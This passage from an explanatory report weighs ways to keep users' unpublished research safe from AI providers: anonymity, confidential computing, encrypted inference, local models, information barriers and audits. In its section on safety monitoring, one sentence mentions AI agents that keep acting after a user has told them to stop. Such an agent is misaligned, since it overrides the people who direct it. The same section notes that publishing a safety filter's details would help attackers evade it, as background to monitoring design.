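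The attack correctly recognised at least one conversation for 50–75% of roughly 30 programmers with earlier conversations on file. It succeeded for up to about 10% of 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot. In both cases, the researchers limited false matches to no more than 10% of people who had no earlier conversations. They had already removed file paths, web addresses and account names from the programmers' messages. Rewriting the messages to disguise personal style gave little protection, since one recognisable conversation is enough.

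The group of programmers was small, so the 50–75% range is rough. But a mathematician who has spent a year on an unusual equation may be even easier to recognise, because few other people would ask about it.

Even perfect anonymity does little to protect an unfinished innovation, because the text still contains the chemist's salt and its dose, as de-identified data does. The Open Anonymity Project says it doesn't hide prompts from the provider. Anonymity makes it harder to single out a well-known researcher's account or to join four months of sessions into one history, and it hides a growing firm's usage from the provider. But the provider can still read, retrieve, analyze and train on the text unless it has separately agreed not to keep it.

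### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to let a provider run a model on a user's text without being able to read the text. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a version built on Intel processors and NVIDIA's AI chips. It works in four steps:

1. **Protected area.** The processor creates a virtual computer whose memory it encrypts with keys that the machine's operator never holds. The AI chips start up in a matching protected mode.
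2. **Encrypted connections.** Data stays encrypted on its way between the processor and the AI chips, and between one AI chip and another, so nobody can read it by tapping a connection.
3. **Remote attestation.** The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software loaded at launch, a short code that would be different if anyone had changed the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software it trusts.
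4. **Sending.** Only if both checks succeed does the device send the message, encrypted so that only the protected area can open it.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the provider's program saves a copy of every message, the chip will still correctly sign that program's fingerprint. An independent reviewer therefore has to inspect the software, and the user's device has to accept only versions that passed the inspection.

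Apple built its Private Cloud Compute system around this idea. Since 2024, iPhones have used it for AI requests too demanding for the phone itself. Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can examine it, and lists each version in a public log. A phone sends a request only to servers whose software fingerprints are in the log, and Apple designed the servers to keep nothing after answering. Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, since it makes the phones, the server chips and the software. But it would be much harder for Apple to secretly install a different program than to break a written promise unnoticed.

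Pham and colleagues list similar services from Google, launched in 2025, and from Meta, launched in 2026 for WhatsApp, but note that such services work only with certain models or providers. Duck.ai has the same limitation. It offers two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, in protected hardware run by the company Tinfoil. Users who want GPT-6.2 or Claude have to let the provider's machines process readable text.

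Duck.ai users can also lose the protection by attaching a file. DuckDuckGo sends uploaded images and files outside the encrypted channel to another company, which scans them for child abuse material and keeps only the ones it flags. Still, the mathematician would do better to paste her proof as text than to upload it as a PDF.

If the software in the protected area has been properly checked, confidential computing prevents the provider's employees and internal search tools from seeing what users write, and prevents the provider from analyzing it or training on it. The provider may still know how often a paying customer uses the service.

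### What protected hardware costs, and whether it holds

The slowdown depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared two models on the same type of machine with and without protection. In protected mode, the models generated about 15% and 17% less text per second and took 22% and 28% longer to produce the first word.

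Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode reduced performance by only 1–3% on newer chips after they tuned the software, but by 30–40% with standard software. They traced much of the difference to the commands the processor sends to the AI chip. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a simplified test with about 181 commands per step, protection lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the commands into a single package, the step took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without.

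Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures. But even the 15–17% loss of speed is small for a firm whose head start is worth millions, so it is a poor excuse for a provider not to offer confidential computing.

Neither study tested whether the protection works. In published attacks, researchers have read secrets out of some protected processors and extracted the keys that chips use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected. Some of these attacks require physical access to the server, and chip makers often say that their products aren't meant to stop an attacker who has it. That may be reasonable when the attacker is a stranger, but the concern here is the provider, which may own the building and so have physical access.

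Even if the hardware's security is broken, people with special skills and a reason to keep quiet would still have to exploit it on purpose. Confidential computing therefore protects well against ideas being routinely absorbed into training sets, but less well against a provider determined to steal a particular proof.

### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can work on data without decrypting it. A simple example shows how this is possible for addition. To add 3 and 4 privately, a user adds the secret numbers 100 and 250 to them and sends the server 103 and 254. The server adds these and returns 357. The user subtracts 350, the sum of the secret numbers, and gets 7, which the server never saw.

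Real systems also have to multiply, which is harder. They can multiply an encrypted number only a limited number of times before they need bootstrapping, a slow step that refreshes the number without decrypting it. Running a language model takes an enormous number of multiplications, so it requires many refreshes.

The user relies only on the mathematics of the encryption and their own device to keep the text secret, and doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip maker. The answer also comes back encrypted. The provider keeps control of its model, so in principle it could offer its best one this way.

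Running a model on encrypted prompts is too slow to be practical for now. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, took 94.5 seconds to read an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, on one NVIDIA H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times don't include writing a reply.

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *SoK* and found that encrypted computation takes roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary computation, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take more than a day. Encrypted systems have run models with up to 8 billion parameters, but only a fifth of the implementations reviewed ran a standard model unchanged with the whole prompt encrypted. Al Badawi and colleagues' conclusion that the technology is impractical for many everyday uses is credible because it goes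 against the interests of their employer, which specialises in encrypted computation.

Encrypted computation is quickly getting faster. On a small, older language model, You and colleagues cut the time on one chip from the 602 seconds reported for an earlier system to 24.6 seconds. But even if every model became another 24 times faster under encryption, encrypted computation would still be about 400 times slower than ordinary computation.

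### Running an open-weight model at home

The software firm can avoid all of this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. No AI provider then receives its inputs, outputs or usage records, which closes the first four routes. The firm still has to keep its machines secure and watch what its tools send out. For example, a coding agent that runs locally but searches the web may reveal the problem the firm is working on through its search terms.

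The hardware needed to run an open-weight model is not always expensive. Stored at half a byte each, the 31 billion parameters of Gemma 4 31B take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop graphics card. The strongest open-weight models are much larger and need several expensive chips. A firm can rent those chips from a company that doesn't compete with it, but then it has to trust that company or use protected hardware there.

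The main disadvantage is a weaker model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and a model that fits on a desktop is further behind. A model from earlier this year can still find most bugs in a payroll program or point out that a business plan ignores shipping costs. But the mathematician may need the strongest model available to get past the step where she is stuck, and her rivals may be using it.

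She could ask a closed model for background and general techniques and keep the decisive step on her own machine, though that is often the step where she most needs help.

Open-weight models also protect people who never use them. Dinneen and Vagle point out that if these models approach the best closed ones, AI companies may lack the market power to force unfavourable data terms on businesses. When customers can leave without losing much, a provider that misuses their work is more likely to lose their business.

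### The conflict with safety monitoring

A provider that can't see any of its users' work can't detect misuse, including attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests. This is why Anthropic attached a retention condition to Fable 5. OpenAI also wants to detect agents that keep acting after a user has told them to stop, so monitoring can protect customers as well as the public.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) presents as an answer to Anthropic's 30-day rule. The customer's content stays on machines the customer controls or, in a version still under development, on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's key. Automated software looks for dangerous patterns across related conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI receives only the type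 and severity of the activity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September. The system doesn't cover consumer accounts. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards takes a similar approach to storage.

These designs are a large improvement on letting staff read stored chats, but they leave some hard problems, including false alarms. If the software mistakes the chemist's questions about flammable electrolytes for an attempt to build a bomb, OpenAI can't read her messages to discover the mistake. She can appeal by sharing them, but then she has to show the provider her unpublished work to get her access back. Researchers in fields that look dangerous would face this choice most often.

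The customer's protection depends on what the software looks for as well as how little it reports. A report that names one of ten categories is far too short to contain a proof, but in the earlier example of ten possible lines of attack, it would be enough to reveal which one works. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would design categories for that purpose.

Remote attestation could let customers check that the provider is running only an approved safety filter. But someone has to approve the filter, and publishing its details would help attackers evade it. An outside inspector could examine the filter in confidence and publish only its fingerprint.

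OpenAI appears to be considering this kind of technology. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each new version has a new fingerprint, and a provider that needs to block a new kind of attack within an hour can't wait a month for an inspection.

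### Which option suits which user?

None of these options prevents rumours that a result exists, and such a rumour prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. The table therefore covers only how well each option protects the work itself.

| Option | Mathematician | Software firm | Founder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-out | A minimum, best set before the first chat | Usually unnecessary on a business account | A minimum |
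| Zero data retention | Available through an intermediary; a good choice when she needs the strongest model | Worth requesting for all API use | Available through an intermediary |
| Access through a cloud company | Practical if her university arranges it | Good if the cloud company isn't a rival | Usually too much trouble at this stage |
| Customer-held keys | Aimed at businesses | Useful for stored code and conversations | Aimed at businesses |
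| Unlinkable requests | Hide her name but not her lemma | Hide its account, though its code may identify it | Useful after removing the names of customers |
| Confidential computing | Good for any step that an available model can handle | Worth requesting from suppliers, especially for unreleased code | Probably the best choice, since a free open-weight model can criticise a plan |
| Encrypted computation | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |
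| Open-weight model on own machines | Safest for the decisive step, if the model is good enough | Best for its most valuable code | Good if the founder already has a suitable computer |

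## Can internal barriers and outside audits make the promise checkable?

A provider that can read its users' work could still keep that work away from the staff who would gain by using it. Banks have had to do this for decades, because a bank's advisers may know that one company is about to buy another while its traders deal in both companies' shares. US law requires brokers to write and enforce policies against misusing such secrets. These policies create an information barrier, a set of rules and access controls that keep one part of an organisation from seeing what another part holds.

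### How banks and law firms separate their staff

A bank's barrier usually works like this:

1. Advisers and traders sit in different places and report to different managers.
2. The computer system opens only the files an employee's job requires, and records who opened them.
3. Compliance staff keep two lists. They use the watch list, which is confidential, to look for suspicious trades. The restricted list tells employees which activities are off limits for particular shares, as CertFuel's *Information Barriers and Watch / Restricted Lists*, a guide for people taking brokers' exams, explains.
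4. If the advisers need someone from the trading side, compliance staff approve and record the move. That person then stops dealing in the shares until the secret is public.
5. Employees who trade on secrets can lose their jobs or go to prison, and regulators can fine the firm.

Law firms use an internal barrier called a screen, mostly when a lawyer arrives from a firm that represented the other side. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the new firm must keep that lawyer out of the case and pay them no part of the fee from it. It must also describe the screen to the lawyer's former client in writing and certify compliance on request. AI providers would do well to copy the fee rule, because restricting access alone leaves the motive to misuse information in place.

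But a law firm that wants to act against a *current* client can't rely on a screen, and generally needs informed consent from both clients. An AI provider that competes with a paying user is closer to this situation, so by lawyers' standards a barrier alone would not be enough.

### Barriers that existed mainly on paper

Virtu Americas executes share orders for large investors and also traded for itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 the firm lacked adequate policies to keep its own traders out of a database of customers' orders. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), the database included each customer's name, the shares, the price and the volume. A large investor may spread a purchase over several days, so a trader who saw Monday's orders could buy ahead of Tuesday's.

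The SEC didn't allege that any trader had done this. It said Virtu didn't know which employees were opening the database and so couldn't test for misuse, according to Sidley (2023). Investment Executive reports that the firm therefore can't now determine whether anyone traded on the data. Virtu paid $2.5 million in December 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC dropped its other claims, including one that Virtu had misled customers about its barriers.

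AI users would benefit from a rule like the one the SEC enforced here, because it let the regulator act against a firm that lacked a barrier without proving that anyone had used the information. The case also shows that a firm has to log access from the start. If an AI provider never recorded who searched the chemist's chats, investigators could not reconstruct that record later.

A firm can also have the right rules and fail to enforce them. The broker Sidoti had a restricted list, physically separate divisions and email monitoring, but Day reports that its procedures were not reasonably designed to enforce those barriers. Its chief executive had roles in research, investment banking and advising a fund, which the barriers were meant to separate. In 2012 SEC staff published a review of 19 brokers. Their concerns included a significant amount of interaction between groups that held confidential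 information and other groups, according to Proskauer. One practice the staff thought effective was checking which employees had opened confidential electronic files, according to JD Supra.

### What an AI provider would have to separate

| At a bank | At an AI provider | What remains difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisers and traders work apart | Staff who can open user sessions do no research or product planning | Senior executives oversee both |
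| Traders can't open clients' files | Researchers, product managers and their AI agents can't reach sessions, summaries or search tools that cover them | A model trained on sessions can carry ideas across |
| The system records who opens a file | The system records every opening, search and export, by people or software | Someone who read a chat for a good reason may remember it |
| Compliance staff check trades against a watch list | Compliance staff check new projects against recent access to sessions | They may have to read the sessions to see a match |
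| A restricted list stops some trading | No good equivalent | The list would itself be a hint |

A restricted list works badly for ideas. If a provider told its mathematicians to stay away from forced blow-up, they would learn that somebody was making progress on it. To compile the list, the provider would also have to search users' chats for promising work, which users don't want. A bank loses little by not trading in one company's shares for a month, but a provider that avoided everything its users work on would have almost nothing left to study.

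The second row shows the largest difference from banking. A bank's barrier separates people and files, but an AI provider's researchers work with a model that the company may have trained on user sessions they aren't allowed to see. The barrier would have to cover training data too. A strict provider could give its research teams only models trained without users' unpublished work, unless those users had agreed.

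In place of a restricted list, the provider could keep a written record of how it chose each research target. Before a project began, the team would record who proposed it, which published work prompted it, what they had heard from outside, including rumours, and whether anyone on the team had recent access to user sessions. The team would add an entry whenever it changed direction, and an outside body would hold a dated copy so that nobody could rewrite the record.

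In the Navier–Stokes dispute, a dated entry in such a record could have shown whether OpenAI narrowed its effort before or after Buckmaster's email. Staff could leave things out, but an omission from a signed document is riskier for them than a vague memory. The record would also give an honest company good evidence that it had reached the idea independently.

### What mathematicians have asked for

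Within days, Andreas Thom turned his complaint about OpenAI into general demands. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) proposes nine principles, two of which concern users' unfinished work.

Under their fifth principle, unpublished research "must be protected by default". They reason that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will matter, so researchers can't be expected to pick out the conversations that need protection. When people use AI through an institution, the AI provider should use inputs, documents, outputs and anything derived from them only to deliver the service. Training, evaluation and the provider's own research would each require explicit, informed consent. This protection is broader than the promises in standard business contracts because it names derived information. But it is written for institutional access, so it may not cover a mathematician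 who pays for her own account.

The sixth principle has no such limit. It forbids anyone with access to another person's non-public ideas from using them to gain priority, and it applies to referees and universities as well as AI companies. Alfes and colleagues compare this misuse to front-running, in which a broker who knows a customer is about to place a large order buys first and profits when the order pushes up the price. They want barriers that work whatever technical route the information takes, and data flows that outsiders can audit.

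The comparison to front-running is apt because the broker receives the customer's order legitimately and only has to act on it early. Front-running is easier to catch, though, because a regulator can compare the time, price and quantity of every order and trade. Research ideas leave no such record unless the provider creates one. The harm also differs, since the broker's customer still gets the shares at a slightly worse price, while a mathematician who comes second may lose nearly all the credit.

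The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has concentrated on what companies publish. According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of the group's nine members about an advisory board, and they decided to form an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on their public statements beyond the obvious confidentiality requirements. The group can advise companies but has no power over them.

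AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. For results that companies release anyway, it asks them to publish:

- the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- how the company came to use AI on that particular problem;
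- for large releases, how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the models failed to solve.

The list of failures helps suspicious users judge whether a company's success matched their private work by chance, because it shows how many other problems the company tried. If a company attempts a thousand problems, some of its successes will coincide with somebody's private work by chance, but a coincidence is more surprising if it attempts only three.

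AGMAI's requirements for a first release don't mention users' data. Published prompts could reveal that an employee had typed in a hint, and an account of how the company chose a problem could reveal that a rumour had influenced the choice. Neither would reveal whether a user's drafts were in the training data. AGMAI's request for evidence about the project therefore complements the call by Alfes and colleagues for control over the data that came before it.

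OpenAI followed part of the advice when it released a large batch of results on October 6. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says it published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used, and statistics on the number of problems attempted. The announcement doesn't mention prompts or how the company chose the problems. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected that OpenAI had ignored the group's central request, to stop this kind of testing, while using the group's advice to claim legitimacy.

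Later that month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard. Two of the more detailed suggestions in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) would reduce what users could lose, though none of its ten top recommendations deals with users' data. Departments could accept job applications that don't mention future research plans, which would put fewer unfinished ideas into files that a reviewer might upload. Mathematicians could also place less value on proving a result first, especially when AI can find the argument with little work.

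### Do barriers hold when money is at stake?

The most detailed court ruling on this question comes from health insurance. UnitedHealth Group owns both the largest US commercial health insurer and Optum, which sells data services to rival insurers. In 2021 it agreed to pay about $13 billion for Change Healthcare, which passes claims between doctors and insurers. The purchase would give Optum rights to use about a quarter of all US commercial claims data. A rival could use an insurer's processed claims to learn that insurer's discounts and payment rules.

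The US government sued to stop the deal, partly because it expected Optum to pass rivals' secrets to UnitedHealth's insurer. Judge Nichols (2022), in *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INCORPORATED et al*, rejected that argument for several reasons:

- UnitedHealth had a long-standing firewall policy and added a specific one for this deal. It barred competing units from rivals' data and from any benefit of it.
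- The evidence did not reflect a single breach.
- Contracts required Optum to protect the data and typically let customers audit its measures.
- Optum earned about $63 billion a year from outside customers, and misuse would put that business at risk.

The government's economist replied that misuse would cost UnitedHealth almost nothing, because customers would never know about it. Nichols called this speculation without real-world evidence. He also noted that no rival insurer had testified that it would innovate less.

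ProPublica criticised the judge's trust in the company. In early 2020, McKinsey consultants told UnitedHealth that Change's data could help its insurer design benefits, and the deal team repeated the idea to the chief executive. In a 2021 memo, a senior executive wrote that colleagues should stop treating the firewalls as a reason not to combine the two businesses' strengths. ProPublica also noted that New York's attorney general found in 2008 that UnitedHealth had taken part in manipulating a database of medical charges run by its own data division. That offence differs from leaking rivals' secrets, but it weakens an argument based on corporate culture.

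The judgment is reasonable as a ruling on the burden of proof, because the government had to show that misuse was likely and couldn't. It is much weaker as evidence that barriers work, because executives' testimony that they knew of no breach means little unless somebody could have detected one. The Virtu case, which the SEC brought a year later, also gives the economist's point some support. The SEC alleged that Virtu's barrier was inadequate during a period when, according to Alston & Bird (2025), customers kept paying the firm significant commissions, relying on its statements about confidentiality.

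UnitedHealth's customers also had more leverage than most AI users. They were large insurers with audit rights, and losing a few of them would hurt UnitedHealth. The judge's argument from lost revenue therefore gives little assurance to a founder on a free AI plan.

Competition authorities often accept firewalls as a condition of a merger. When the chip maker Broadcom bought Brocade in 2017, it was already making chips for Brocade's competitor Cisco. The US Federal Trade Commission required Broadcom to put the staff who handled Cisco's secrets in separate facilities with a separate computer system. Broadcom's position closely resembles that of an AI provider whose customer is also a rival. But Broadcom had to protect one named company and knew which files were Cisco's, while an AI provider has millions of users and often can't tell which of their files contain a valuable secret.

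Google's 2022 promises to Britain's competition authority show that monitoring may reveal little about whether an internal barrier works. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which advertisers use to track people between websites, from its Chrome browser. It promised that after the removal it would not use certain data of its own, such as Chrome browsing histories, to gain an advantage in advertising. An outside trustee and a technical expert monitored Google, and the authority regularly reported that it was complying. But Google then decided to keep the cookies, and in October 2025 the authority released it from the promises. The main limits on data were meant to apply after the cookies were removed, so the reports provide little evidence about whether the barrier would have held.

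### What an auditor could check

An auditor would naturally start with the provider's access logs. Suppose staff open 10,000 user sessions in a year, ten of them improperly, and the auditor examines 500 at random. The sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one access was improper, the chance is 5%, and the auditor still has to recognise it as improper. Looking for suspicious patterns would be more effective, such as a reviewer who opened several chats about electrolytes and joined the battery team a month later.

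An auditor could also search the training data for the chemist's text, or for her salt. This is much more reliable than testing the finished model, but the auditor has to know that the provider has handed over every dataset, including summaries and scores made from users' reactions.

A provider could use cryptography to show that a user's file is not on its list of training files. It would compute a digital fingerprint for each training file, sort the fingerprints, and publish one short code that commits it to the whole list. If the list contained 120, 348 and 561, and a chemist's file had the fingerprint 400, the provider could prove her file was absent by proving that 348 and 561 were next to each other in the list, without showing her anyone else's files. But changing one comma gives a file a new fingerprint, so this method can't detect a reworded draft.

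The list also doesn't prove that the provider trained the model on those files and nothing else. The provider could save copies of the model throughout training, and the auditor could repeat randomly chosen stretches to check that the listed data turns one copy into the next. Repeating 1% of the training would take about 1% of the original computing, but it would have only a 1% chance of catching a provider that slipped secret data into a single stretch. Different chips also give slightly different results, so the auditor has to tolerate small mismatches and might miss a small amount of extra data. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the provider carried out the whole run as claimed, without revealing the data or the model, but producing one for a large model still takes far too much computing.

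Planted markers let outsiders test a provider without relying on its records. An auditor writes 1,000 nonsense phrases of the same form, picks one at random and types it into a test account that has opted out of training. Later the auditor measures how confidently a new model predicts each phrase. If the provider kept its promise, the planted phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Three separate markers would all rank first by chance only once in a billion tests. But the auditor would have to repeat each marker many times, because models barely memorize a phrase that appears only once in their training data. Software that removes duplicates or odd text might also delete the markers. So a weak result would not prove that the provider kept its promise, though a strong one would show that the sessions had reached training.

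An auditor could test for the theft of ideas by planting a false lead. Mapmakers used to draw streets that didn't exist, so that a copied map would contain them. The auditor could pose as a chemist, report excellent results with a salt that nobody has any reason to try, and later check whether the provider's laboratory had ordered it. This would test at once all the routes by which ideas from the auditor's sessions could reach the laboratory, including a remark over lunch. It works less well in mathematics, because an AI model can often detect a false lemma.

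An audit cannot establish what a researcher remembers or what a manager thought on hearing a rumour. It also cannot show that a model's suggestion came from one user's session if published papers could have led to the same suggestion. Auditors create further risks because they may see users' secrets and the provider usually pays them. An auditor should therefore have no clients in the users' fields, and someone other than the provider should choose the auditor.

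### Four proposals for new rules

Dinneen and Vagle make four suggestions, some of which would do much more than others to make a promise checkable. One is a safe harbour for sharing negotiated data terms, modelled on a 1984 law that allowed American chip makers to do early research together. The safe harbour would cost almost nothing and would help businesses ask for better promises, including audit rights, but it wouldn't by itself reveal whether a provider kept them.

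The proposal for transparency about training data and outside audits directly addresses the problem of checking the promise. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of their training for regulators. An audit of training alone would miss an employee who reads a chat or a product manager who studies usage figures, so audits should also cover access logs and project records.

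The duty borrowed from the telephone rule would protect people who can't negotiate a contract. How much it would help the mathematician depends largely on what counts as express consent. If accepting the standard consumer terms were enough, the duty would add little to the protection she already has.

Dinneen and Vagle suggest that states could add statutory damages for each violation to their trade-secret laws, and they think California would matter most. Without better detection, the damages would have to be very large to deter misuse. In the earlier invented example, with a 1% chance of discovery, using the idea would remain profitable until damages rose from $100 million to $700 million. Heavy damages for each violation could also ruin a company that mistakenly put a million users' chats in the wrong folder, so lawmakers might reserve them for deliberate misuse.

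Dinneen and Vagle warn that strict rules could stifle innovation if they come before anyone knows much about whether providers are misusing customers' data. That is a good reason to delay heavy penalties, but not record-keeping. If providers don't keep access logs in 2026, nobody will be able to create them in 2028, whereas a legislature could still raise damages then if they proved too low.
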